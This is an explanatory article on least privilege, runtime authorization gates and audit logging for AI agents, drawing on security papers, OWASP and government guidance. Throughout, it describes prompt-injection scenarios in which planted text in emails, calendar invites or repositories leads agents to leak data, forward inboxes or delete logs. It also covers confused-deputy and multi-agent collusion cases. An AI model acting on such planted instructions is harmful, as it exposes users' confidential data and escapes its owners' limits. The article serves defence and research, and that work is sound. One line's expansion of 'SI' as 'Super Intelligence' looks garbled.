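# Measuring and enforcing least privilege and action logging for AI agents

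## How AI agents get access and leave records

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which takes in text and generates text. Ordinary software around the model turns some of the generated text into operations on real systems, so an agent, unlike a chatbot on its own, can open files, query databases, send messages and make payments. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe agents as systems that decide and act "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals".

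How much harm an AI agent can do depends on its access, and people need records of its actions to establish afterwards what it did. Access control and logging are old subjects in computer security, and most of their vocabulary predates AI agents by decades.

A lawyer might ask their firm's document agent to read the folder for one matter (a single case or piece of client work), write a summary, and email it to the client with two of the documents attached. The agent would have one tool for reading files and another for sending email. This routine task raises nearly every problem in least privilege and action logging because it involves confidential material and an outside recipient.

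### One tool call, from request to log entry

A tool call is one request by an agent to a program or service, with its arguments, such as the recipient of an email. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, uses a broad definition that includes any request from the model that causes a system outside the model to read, write, compute, transmit or otherwise act on information. Under this definition, reading a file and sending one are both tool calls.

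Before the document agent acts, its host program (the software that runs the model) gives the model the lawyer's instruction and a description of each tool. After several calls to read the folder, the model generates a short block of structured text that names the email tool and fills in a recipient, a subject, a body and a list of attachments. This block is a proposal, and the email has not been sent. Surapani and colleagues insist that the surrounding system, not the model, must decide whether the call is allowed.

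The host program now passes the request to the firm's mail service under an identity, the name by which a system identifies the party making a request. The lawyer's user account is one such identity. The agent may have its own account or borrow the lawyer's, in which case the mail service cannot distinguish the two. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial paper from which the field still takes its basic principles, calls the entity that receives authorizations a "principal" and describes it as the unit of accountability in a computer system. When an agent borrows the lawyer's account, it becomes unclear which of them is accountable for a request.

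To back up the claimed identity, the host program presents a credential, which is data that serves as proof of who is asking. The simplest kind is an API key, a fixed secret string. Anyone who has the string can use it, and the receiving service cannot tell the intended agent from a thief. Many systems instead use tokens under a standard called OAuth, which lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. A token carries an expiry time and one or more scopes, which are named bundles of permission such as "email.send". OAuth is also the main authorization method in the Model Context Protocol, a common interface through which agents find and call outside tools. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 tools for the protocol in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

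A permission is the technical ability of an identity to perform a given operation on a given resource. Reading a file and changing it are separate permissions. In the access check, the mail service compares the request with the permissions it has recorded. The check has two parts that people often confuse: authentication establishes which identity the credential belongs to, and authorization establishes whether that identity may perform the requested operation. Saltzer and Schroeder picture a wall around each protected object, with a door and a guard who checks that something the visitor has matches something the guard knows.

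For the document agent, this check is coarse. As Surapani and colleagues point out, a scope like "email.send" doesn't specify the task, the recipient or the permitted content. The result is the same whether the agent is sending a two-page summary to the client or the entire folder to a stranger. In either case, the email leaves the firm, the mail service returns a short confirmation, and the host program adds that confirmation to the text from which the model generates its next step.

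The last step is to record the action in an audit log, a time-ordered record that lets someone establish later who did what. A good entry for the email would contain the lawyer's instruction, the tool's name and arguments, the identity and the scope of its token, the outcome of the access check, the time, and the service's response. The host program can write a trace of the call while the mail service separately writes a delivery record, and either can exist without the other. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and handoffs to other agents as what such records should cover. It leaves out the model's internal states, which makes the requirement achievable with ordinary engineering.

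### Three principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about computers shared by many people. In one of their examples, an airline's reservation agents can make and cancel bookings but cannot print the full passenger list, so a police request for the list has to go through the right level of management. Their paper gives eight design principles for such systems, of which least privilege and complete mediation matter most for AI agents. It also discusses compromise recording, an idea from physical security that applies to logs.

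Least privilege is the principle that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or an error. Saltzer and Schroeder add that it also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone asks whether a privilege was misused, because fewer programs held it. If the document agent can open only one matter folder, investigators looking into a leak from a different matter can rule it out without reading any logs. If its credential opens every folder in the firm, the summary still comes out fine, so nobody notices the extra access on an ordinary day. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly observe that design flaws that create unwanted access paths go unnoticed in normal use, because normal use seldom tries those paths.

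Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". It requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and suspicion of any design that saves time by reusing the result of an earlier check. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns about systems that check an agent's permissions only once, at start-up, and then keep acting on a stale "allow". If a law firm takes a lawyer off a matter at noon, the lawyer's document agent will keep reading the folder all afternoon if its only check was at nine.

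Compromise recording is the idea that a mechanism that reliably records a break-in can replace a more elaborate one that prevents it. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper gives the example of a flimsy file cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. Anyone can get at the papers, but only by wrecking the cabinet, which the next legitimate user will notice. They doubted that this would work as well for computers, because a break-in usually causes no physical damage, and a clever attacker can undo the logical damage and alter the stored records of tampering.

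In a hypothetical scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organization gives a software-update agent broad write access to its file systems. An insider asks the agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both, so the excess access also causes the loss of log records.

None of the three is an absolute rule. Saltzer and Schroeder say their principles serve best as warnings that a design may have a problem, and that a designer who finds a violation should check whether the problem matters.

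### Two measures, and enforcement before or after the act

To measure least privilege, an evaluator compares the permissions an agent holds with those its task requires. The document agent, for example, needs only to read one folder and send email to one client. To measure logging, the evaluator compares the log with what the agent actually did. An agent can do perfectly on either measure and fail the other. For instance, a document agent confined to its folder may leave no log at all.

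A rule can use either measure, and an organization can enforce it at two moments. The first is before an action, when a runtime gate, a component outside the model, inspects each tool call and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to approve.

Surapani and colleagues give a constructed example of this. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings, and one of the invitations contains an instruction to send the user's salary details to an outside address. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read, and the model acts on them as though they came from its user. The gate lets the assistant read the calendar but blocks the call to the personnel system and then the outgoing email. It logs each decision, and the user can overrule it. The gate does not have to recognize the planted line as an attack, because the task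 gave the assistant permission to read a calendar and the two blocked calls fall outside that permission.

The document agent is a harder case because sending email is part of its job. If a letter in the matter folder contains a planted instruction to copy everything to another address, a gate that checks only the type of operation will allow the resulting email. The gate would also need to check the recipient and attachments, and someone would have to specify in advance which ones are acceptable.

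Enforcement after an action consists of detection, revocation and correction. Nian and colleagues describe a business agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The company can search its logs to find out what happened, whether the agent broke a rule, and which person or component was responsible. It can also withdraw the agent's credential and ask the recipient to delete the email. Monitoring after the fact helps with audits, but some effects, such as the sending of this email, cannot be reversed.

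Saltzer and Schroeder noted that it is hard to decide when to revoke access to a file that someone is using. Immediate withdrawal may badly disrupt the work, but letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realized that the contents are sensitive. An operator faces the same choice when an agent is halfway through a long task.

Terminology varies between authors. Nian and colleagues use "enforce" only for checks at run time and "detect" for scanning an agent's code before deployment, whereas security teams commonly use "detect" for noticing an incident after it has begun.

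### Why agents strain existing controls

Organizations built most of their access controls for people and fixed programs. An employee has a role, works at human speed and can explain a decision. A fixed program, such as a nightly backup job, runs the same code against the same resources, so an administrator can read the code and work out which permissions it needs. By contrast, an agent chooses its steps at run time, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that identical prompts can lead to different actions on different runs, so an administrator can't determine the required permissions from the code. An agent also reads text from strangers, which can change what it does next; a phishing email may be enough to make an agent that monitors an inbox download malware. Some agents start other agents to handle parts of a task. Each handoff can lose some of the original instruction,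 so the service at the end of the chain may receive a valid credential with no record of who requested the work or what limits they intended. Security engineers call the resulting failure a confused deputy, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. Agents also produce very large logs, which contain long chains of generated reasoning and all the text the agent has read. Much of this content is repetitive or irrelevant to oversight.

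Some of this is a matter of degree, since people also fall for phishing emails and programs have always called other programs. The unpredictability of an agent's steps is harder to deal with, because least privilege assumes that someone can say what the job needs. In a concept paper released for comment in February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". NIST has since released a summary of the replies. The project is still soliciting comments, according to its web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is short for "Super Intelligence", the page's newer term for AI).

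## What least privilege means for an agent

For an agent, least privilege means holding only the permissions its task needs, and only while the task needs them. To apply it, someone has to decide what counts as a permission, whose need sets the limit, and when the need ends.

A permission is a technical ability, so an instruction cannot take one away. If a law firm tells its document agent never to open other clients' matters but gives it a credential that opens them, the agent will probably follow the instruction, but it still has permission to open them. Surapani and colleagues agree that a model trained to respect such limits proposes fewer unauthorized actions, but they treat this as a first filter because compliance is probabilistic.

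The permissions an agent needs depend on its current task, not its general role. The document agent may work on forty matters over a year. If the firm gives it permanent access to all forty folders, its role will use every permission eventually, but while it works on one matter, the other thirty-nine are excess privilege, meaning permissions that the agent holds but its task does not need. The opposite error is a privilege shortfall, where the task needs a permission that the agent lacks. Both errors matter, because an agent with no permissions would have no excess privilege but could not do its task.

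Limiting a permission to the time it is needed is hard, because credentials expire after a fixed period and tasks vary in length. A one-hour token stays valid for fifty minutes after a ten-minute task ends, but expires halfway through a two-hour task. An agent may also stop needing a permission partway through a task. Once the document agent has read the folder and written its summary, it may not need most of the files again. Surapani and colleagues call this "authorization decay" and note that a call that was valid as a task's first step may be invalid as its fiftieth. Checking again at every step creates another problem, because people who face constant requests for approval tend to choose "remember my approval", which turns a task-scoped permission back into a standing one.

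### Five levels of restriction

Surapani and colleagues argue that least privilege for agents has to hold at five levels, because restricting one level can leave another unrestricted.

The **tool inventory** is the set of tools the model can see. The document agent needs a file reader and an email sender. Developers often add extra tools by accident. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks for language-model applications, describes two ways this happens. A developer who wants an agent to read documents picks a ready-made extension that can also modify and delete them, or a developer stops using an extension after a trial and forgets to remove it. The number of tools is a poor guide to an agent's power, because an agent with a single tool that runs any command on the computer can do more than one with twenty narrow tools.

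At the **invocation** level, least privilege means that the agent calls a tool only when the current step requires it. The document agent has no reason to send email while it is still reading the folder. If one of the documents contains a planted instruction to forward everything to a stranger, a check at this level can block the resulting call. The check no longer helps once the agent reaches the step that requires sending email.

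The **argument** level covers the details of the call, such as the file path, the recipient or the payment amount. For the document agent, these would be one folder, one client's address and two attachments. Limits at this level have to provide most of the protection, although the lawyer may have let the agent choose which two documents to attach.

The **data** level limits how much of a tool's output goes back to the model. The matter folder might contain the client's bank details, which the summary does not need. If the file reader redacts them, the model cannot copy them into an email. They could still be sent in an attachment if the email tool takes whole files from the folder by name.

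**Delegation** concerns which permissions an agent passes to a sub-agent. If the document agent starts a second agent to summarize a long exhibit, the second agent needs permission to read that exhibit and nothing else. It should not receive the email permission merely because the first agent has it.

A tool's functions and the permissions of the credential behind it need separate limits. OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarizes incoming mail through an extension that can also send messages. An attacker's email tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it. OWASP offers three fixes: an extension that can only read mail, a read-only token for the mail service, or a rule that the user must review every draft and press "send". A read-only extension doesn't remove the need for a read-only token, because a thief could still use a full-access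 token to send mail.

### Least agency and least autonomy

Having the user press "send" limits the assistant's autonomy, its freedom to act without a person. OWASP treats excessive autonomy and excessive permissions as separate causes of harm, and security writers now call the remedy for excessive autonomy "least agency". In December 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced a list of risks specific to agents. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the list introduces least agency as the principle that an agent should have only the minimum autonomy required for safe, bounded tasks. NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes research on the identities of software and machines, says that least privilege limits what an identity can access, while least agency limits what it can do with that access before checking back.

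An agent can have minimal access and still have too much autonomy. Suppose the document agent can read one folder and email one client, and its credential expires when the email goes out. The folder includes the lawyer's candid notes on the weaknesses of the case, which the agent needs for an accurate summary. The agent copies them word for word into the summary and emails it to the client. It used only the permissions its task required, and the harm came from sending the email before the lawyer had read it.

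Conversely, an agent can have almost no autonomy and a great deal of excess privilege. Another firm gives its agent a credential for every folder and lets it email anyone, but requires a lawyer to approve each call. Little will go wrong while the lawyer pays attention, but Surapani and colleagues warn that too many confirmations lead people to approve mechanically. OWASP allows the approval step to be either in the agent's extension or in the system that carries out the action. If it is in the extension, a thief who has copied the credential can bypass it by calling the mail service directly.

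A limit on an agent's autonomy can also be a limit on its permissions. If the mail service blocks every email until the lawyer approves it, the document agent no longer has the technical ability to send email on its own. The reasons for the two limits still differ, because the agent's task determines whether it must be able to send email, while the need for a lawyer's review depends on how much damage a bad email would do and whether anyone could undo it. NHI Mgmt Group, summarizing a blog post by the software company WorkOS, similarly counts the reversibility of an agent's actions as one dimension of agency, along with the scope of its actions, the depth of its planning and how widely it can delegate.

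*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) defines "least autonomy" as a limit on how far agents can influence one another and combine their permissions, so the term is not a synonym for least privilege. The definition does not include human checkpoints.

### When nobody knows the needs in advance

A lawyer might ask the document agent to find out why a client's last three invoices were wrong. The answer could be in the billing system, the timesheets, an old email or the engagement letter, so nobody can list the necessary permissions at the start. Granting every permission that might be relevant gives the agent much more access than the task requires, but if it has only the permissions it is certain to need, it stops at its first step.

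The usual solution is to judge need step by step. The agent starts with few permissions and receives another when a particular action requires it. Least privilege then applies to each action instead of the whole task, and someone or something has to decide whether the action is necessary. If the agent's own request is enough, the limit offers little protection, because a planted instruction can produce a request as easily as the lawyer's question can. The decision therefore has to depend on something outside the model, such as a rule that invoice queries may access the named client's billing records but not personnel files.

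Surapani and colleagues trace the difficulty to the way people assign work. An instruction such as "summarize and send the report" expresses a goal, but a computer can enforce only an "authorization envelope", a structured statement of the operations, objects, recipients, time window and depth of delegation that a task permits. Someone or something has to translate the instruction into an envelope, and an ambiguous instruction has several reasonable translations.

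### When an agent inherits its user's access

Many agents run under the account of the person who uses them. One advantage is that the agent cannot reach anything its user couldn't. OWASP warns about a worse arrangement, in which an extension meant to read one user's documents connects through a privileged account that can open everyone's. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two similar examples: a calendar bot that can see all meeting data rather than only the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

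An agent that inherits all of its user's access still does not meet the definition of least privilege. A senior lawyer may have good reason to open 200 matters, but an agent summarizing one of them does not need access to the other 199. OWASP recommends both that the agent act in the context of the specific user and that it have the minimum privileges necessary. The user's access is one upper bound on the agent's permissions. The organization that runs the agent sets another, since it may prohibit its agents from doing things the user is entitled to do. If U is the set of permissions the user holds, O the set the organization allows its agents, and N the set the task needs, then the agent should receive only the permissions in all three, U ∩ O ∩ N. If the task needs a permission outside U or O, the agent should not receive it, and should fail or ask.

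### When narrow permissions combine

Suppose the firm splits the document agent's work in two. One agent reads matter folders and saves drafts to a shared folder, and another reads the shared folder and emails clients. Neither agent alone can open a matter and send its contents outside the firm, but together they can. A reviewer who checks each agent against its own task will find nothing wrong.

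Parisel offers a formal way to search for such combinations. The method places a company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the root and divisions and teams below it. The distance between two different resources is F × 2^−(2D+1), where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, and F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that rises with their sensitivity. In Parisel's example, a market-risk report belongs to Finance and a deployment policy to Engineering. The smallest unit that contains both is Operations, at depth 1, and F is 1.75, so the distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. Two equally sensitive resources in different teams within Finance are about 0.05 apart.

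The next step is to draw an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second can read, or if the two can exchange messages, provided that the distance between the resources they handle reaches a threshold set by the company. An agent's "effective autonomy" is its own permissions plus those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows. A system meets the least-autonomy condition if no agent's effective autonomy spans more than a set budget, the company has authorized every arrow, and no pair of agents matches any of several dangerous patterns.

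The same example contains one of those patterns. A requesting agent writes evidence to a review queue. A deciding agent reads it and writes a decision, which can unlock a restricted release that the requesting agent is set up to read. The requesting agent can thus influence the decision that gives it access, so the pair fails even though each agent passes the individual check. The requesting agent's own permissions span about 0.05, or 0.22 counting the deciding agent's, well within the budget of 0.5.

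Parisel uses a constructed example and does not test how many false alarms the method would raise in a real company, though there would probably be quite a few. The method assumes that an agent can exploit every permission of every agent it can reach, and it ignores the order and timing of actions. Parisel treats a positive result as grounds for review, not as proof that information has flowed or that agents have colluded.

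A single agent can also combine permissions. Surapani and colleagues describe a personal assistant that draws on a calendar, location data, email and contacts, and can infer relationships that none of the four reveals alone. They conclude that least privilege must apply to whole workflows and to derived information. This is sensible, but not every combination is excessive. The original document agent's task required it to both read a folder and send email. Splitting the work between two agents adds protection only if the firm decides to keep reading and sending separate and enforces that separation at the shared folder.

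### The confused deputy

The confused deputy is a harder case because the failure can occur even when a program has exactly the permissions it needs. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its home directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

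Excess privilege was only part of the problem. The compiler needed to write one file in its home directory and could write them all. Restricting it to the statistics file would have saved the billing records, but a user could still have named the statistics file as the output file, and the compiler would have overwritten it using a permission it needed. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler running with authority from two sources, its user and its home directory, with no way to indicate which one it was using for a given request. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and carries the permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so the compiler could not write debugging output to a file the user had no right to change.

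AI agents are unusually exposed to this problem because they read instructions and untrusted material as one stream of text. Surapani and colleagues describe a case where a user asks an agent to summarize invoices from an inbox. One message requests a payment, and the agent hands that request to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only limit. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It cannot detect that the request began with a stranger's email. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework in the literature they reviewed that applies Hardy's approach all the way from the user to the final tool.

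Two scenarios from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners show how much of the problem ordinary least privilege can solve. In one, an organization gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in its workflow and uses the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out each action.

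Some of that access was probably unnecessary. An agent that approves purchases has to read contracts, but it may not have to rewrite them. Its job is to approve payments, so the organization can't remove that permission entirely. It could limit the permission to known vendors and amounts that match an existing order, and require each request to carry the authority of someone entitled to make it. The limits would reduce what the attacker could steal, and checking the requester's authority would address the confusion itself.

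In the other scenario, a software-update agent deletes firewall logs at the request of an insider outside the privileged IT group, so a low-privileged person is steering a high-privileged agent. Under least privilege, the agent could not have deleted the logs for anyone, because installing a patch does not require that permission. The insider could still have told it to install the patch at a damaging moment, since installing patches is its job. Preventing that requires a check on who may give the order.

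### Is there a fact about what an agent needs?

A sceptic could object that the definition is unclear because a general-purpose agent can complete most tasks in several ways, each with its own permissions. The document agent could attach two files to an email, which requires permission to send attachments, or upload them to a client portal and send a link, which requires access to the portal. Neither set of permissions contains the other, so there is no single least set, and almost any permission would help under some plan. On this view, an evaluator's finding of excess privilege reflects a preference about how the agent should have worked.

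An organization can set a policy for what each task requires. Once the firm decides to send client documents as attachments, portal access is excess for this task. Organizations already do this for people. The airline in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper had to decide that printing a full passenger list was not part of a reservation agent's job, because the work of taking reservations didn't settle the question.

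The objection also overstates how much policy has to decide. If a permission is part of every plan that an informed person would accept as reasonable for the task, such as reading the matter folder, withholding it is a shortfall under any sensible policy. A permission that is part of no reasonable plan, such as deleting firewall logs to install a patch, is excess whatever the policy says. Policy has to settle only the permissions that some reasonable plans include and others don't. The document agent has few of these, but an agent with an open-ended task may have very many, and for that agent the objection still largely applies.

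When a policy defines what access a task needs, a measurement of least privilege can be no better than that policy. A firm could declare that every task needs every folder, and agents with access to all of them would then comply perfectly. A finding that an agent meets least privilege therefore means little without the policy that defined the need.

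## How permissions are narrowed before and during a task

A policy that defines which permissions each task needs has no effect until something outside the model applies it. Software can apply the policy when it issues credentials for a task, when the agent makes a tool call, or when the agent asks for more access during the task.

### Standing and task-scoped permissions

A standing permission stays active whether or not a task is running, while a task-scoped permission is granted for one task and ends with it. Companies have mostly given employees standing permissions based on their roles. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, describes this as a compromise, because adjusting a person's access for every task would take too much staff time. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can read it and adjust the agent's access.

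*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, which stores code in repositories. With one common type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository its user can open. To summarize the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. A token that could only read that repository would have prevented a reported attack, in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to publish private code. But if the user next asks the assistant to fix a failing build, it needs to write code, which that token doesn't allow.

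Task-scoped permissions require infrastructure to issue and withdraw them. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) lists this infrastructure as a drawback, along with more complicated workflows when scopes are narrow and less autonomy for agents than under a long-lived identity.

Checking each tool call does not by itself solve the problem of standing permissions, because every call an agent makes can be authorized while a permission it no longer needs remains available to an attacker. *CreepScope* (2026) measures access that remains open after an agent has used it, and treats the authorization of individual calls and least privilege over a permission's whole life as separate properties.

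### Issuing credentials for one task

Noyan's system issues a permission only if it passes three checks. The first is a fixed ceiling for each department. The second is a classifier, a small model that predicts from the task description which of 15 permissions the task requires. The third is a set of rules against dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and making web requests, which together would let an agent copy data out of the company. If a permission fails any check, the agent never receives a credential for it, so a compromised agent can't misuse that credential.

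Noyan wrote the three combination rules by hand from a company policy document. The design trusts the classifier, the service that issues credentials, and the orchestrator, which is the program that coordinates the agent's work.

To test the design, Noyan used 600 synthetic tasks from six departments of a fictional company, each labelled with the permissions it needed. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. Noyan compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model from Anthropic, which had six examples in its instructions. RoBERTa-large granted at least one unnecessary permission on 23% of tasks and omitted at least one necessary permission on 21%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 42% and 11%.

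Noyan also weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk and calculated how much of the total weight each arrangement removed, compared with an agent that held all 15 permissions. Narrowing by task removed far more than narrowing by department. The department ceiling alone removed 27.9%, the task classifier alone removed 84.2%, and the two together removed 84.4%.

The 84.4% figure also gives credit for removing permissions that a task needs, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%. Noyan's other results imply that a system that always granted exactly the right permissions would score at most about 85%, so the tested system came close to the ideal score partly by being too strict. With the ceiling and classifier combined, 23% of tasks lacked a permission they needed. Before the experiments, Noyan had set two conditions for deployment. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a needed permission,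 and precision (the share of granted permissions that were necessary, averaged across permission types) had to be at least 0.90. No setting of either model met both conditions.

Some of the remaining errors came from the permissions themselves. Database reads accounted for 34% of the weighted excess because a single permission covered both harmless and sensitive data, which a better classifier could not separate.

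The combination rules made no difference while the classifier was working, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan also tested the rules without the classifier, as a fallback in case an attacker bypassed it. The rules removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted permissions in three departments, but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not use both permissions in the pair. A rule that acted only when an agent tried to use the second permission would avoid most of these errors. Noyan proposes such a rule but did not test it.

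All the test tasks were legitimate, so the experiment did not measure an attack success rate. The classifier's training and test data came from the same six departments, so its accuracy could be lower in other departments.

### Checking each call

Task-scoped credentials still allow everything within their scope until the task ends. A runtime gate can be stricter because it examines each call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common agent frameworks, found that the frameworks let developers choose an agent's tools but do not check by default whether each call is authorized.

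In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) built a gate that uses the OAuth scopes services already publish. The agent first submits a plan of the calls it intends to make. A solver then finds the set of scopes that together permit every planned call while minimizing Σ cost(v) · x(v), where cost(v) is the number of operations scope v allows and x(v) is 1 if the set includes v and 0 if it doesn't. The best set is not obvious by inspection because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, for instance, 24 of the 37 operations are available under more than one scope.

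MiniScope then asks the user to refuse any new scope or approve it once, for the session, or permanently. It keeps the user's real credentials and gives the agent a session token that works only through the gate. The design treats the user's decisions and the services' published descriptions of their scopes as trusted, and the model and anything the tools return as untrusted.

Zhu and colleagues tested the solver on synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, and compared it with five models that chose the scopes themselves. GPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the solver's choice in 70% to 83% of cases, while Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-70B matched it in 20% to 34%. On tasks that involved several applications, GPT 5's scopes allowed 1.12 times as many operations as the solver's, and Qwen3-30B's allowed 2.19 times as many.

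These results depend on the solver's definition of cost. A scope that allows five harmless read operations has a higher cost than one that allows only deletion, although the second could do more damage. Zhu and colleagues say that developers can substitute another cost model. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) also points out that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the lowest-cost set is unique. When two sets tie, the solver chooses between them arbitrarily.

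Zhu and colleagues' security argument for MiniScope is that no call can run outside the scopes the user has approved. They did not measure how many attacks it stops. In their example, an email contains a planted instruction to delete the message after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope asks the user for permission to delete mail, which gives the user a chance to notice that something is wrong.

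AgenTRIM acts slightly earlier by restricting which tools the agent can see at each step, according to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026).

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks the arguments of a call as well as its type. A Progent policy is a list of rules that each allow or forbid calls to one tool under certain conditions. Progent applies "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the task goes on.

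In the main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week". The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent messages to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The policy model therefore proposes three new rules, which allow the agent to read recent emails, look up the user's Slack details and post a message.

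Before the new policy takes effect, a solver compares it with the old one. A change from policy P to P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of calls that P allows. Progent applies narrowings automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. The three new rules are an expansion, and in this example the approver accepts them. The agent then looks up the user's Slack name, "alice", and the policy model limits posting to that recipient. This is a narrowing, so it takes effect at once.

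Next, the agent reads 20 recent emails. One contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address, and the agent's model proposes a call to the email-sending tool with that address as the recipient. The gate finds no rule that allows the tool, blocks the call, and returns an error message that gives the reason and repeats the user's original request. The agent continues and posts its summary to "alice", which the policy allows. If the planted text had also led the policy model to propose a rule for sending email, the solver would have classified the change as an expansion and held it for approval.

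Shi and colleagues tested Progent with OpenAI's gpt-4o as both the agent's model and the policy model. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks with planted instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark. They report little or no loss of success on legitimate tasks. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

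These tests assumed a careless user who approved every expansion, so the solver's check stopped nothing, and the fall to 1.0% came from the rules that gpt-4o wrote. When Shi and colleagues simulated a careful reviewer instead, no attack succeeded. They also tried attacks on the policy model itself, such as planted instructions to allow all tools, and these raised the success rate only slightly.

Progent prevents fewer attacks when the agent's model already resists most of them. Attacks on an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that try to steer the agent to a different but legitimate hotel, because choosing a hotel is part of the task and no permission rule would block it.

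### Taking the limits from the user's request

Progent generates its first policy from only the request and the list of available tools. When Shi and colleagues switched off all later policy changes to measure the first policy's effect, attack success on AgentDojo still fell from 39.9% to 2.5%. For these tasks, the request alone usually contained enough information to exclude the attacker's action.

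PAuth, a design that Surapani and colleagues review, also derives an agent's permissions from the user's request. If the lawyer asks the document agent to email a summary to one client, that request would authorize only an email to that client.

This works less well when the request is ambiguous. If the lawyer asks the agent to "send the client the important documents", the system has to guess which ones, ask, or refuse. Guessing leads it to grant too few permissions or too many. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which frontier models did both, omitting permissions that tasks needed and granting unused or sensitive ones. Telling a model to be more cautious would reduce the excess permissions, but the model would probably omit more of the necessary ones.

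The request in Progent's example is also difficult because it tells the agent to follow instructions in an email. Limits taken strictly from the request would let the agent find the email but not act on it. To finish the task, the system has to accept new limits from text that the user did not write. The solver can detect that the limits have expanded, but not whether Alice or an attacker wrote the instruction that expanded them, so a person or a further rule has to decide whether to allow the expansion.

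An attacker might also manipulate the request. Shi and colleagues assume that the user's request is benign, so Progent does not protect against this. Zhu and colleagues trust the user's instruction but not everything in the message, since a user may paste a web page or customer email that contains planted text. Noyan acknowledges that the permission classifier will grant too much if someone tampers with the task description.

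One partial remedy is to limit an agent's permissions before it reads any outside material. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) does this for coding agents with a system called CapScope, which sets a ceiling for the whole task before repository text or tool output is available. The agent requests permissions for each sub-agent it starts, and these must fall within the ceiling. An instruction hidden in the code therefore can't raise the ceiling, but one that the user pasted into the original request might.

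### Access that expands and contracts

A fixed limit on an agent's permissions has to allow everything the task might need. Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege", in which access grows when the agent needs it and shrinks again automatically. Their paper presents the concept and a small simulation, but they have not tested it on real agents.

Under this scheme, an agent has a small baseline of permanent access. It can request more within limits its owner has set in advance, and each addition is a lease that expires. The organization's security team sets a ceiling that forbids certain combinations, mainly untrusted text, sensitive data and an external or state-changing channel in the same session. The session's labels for these remain after a lease ends, because what the agent read is still in its context.

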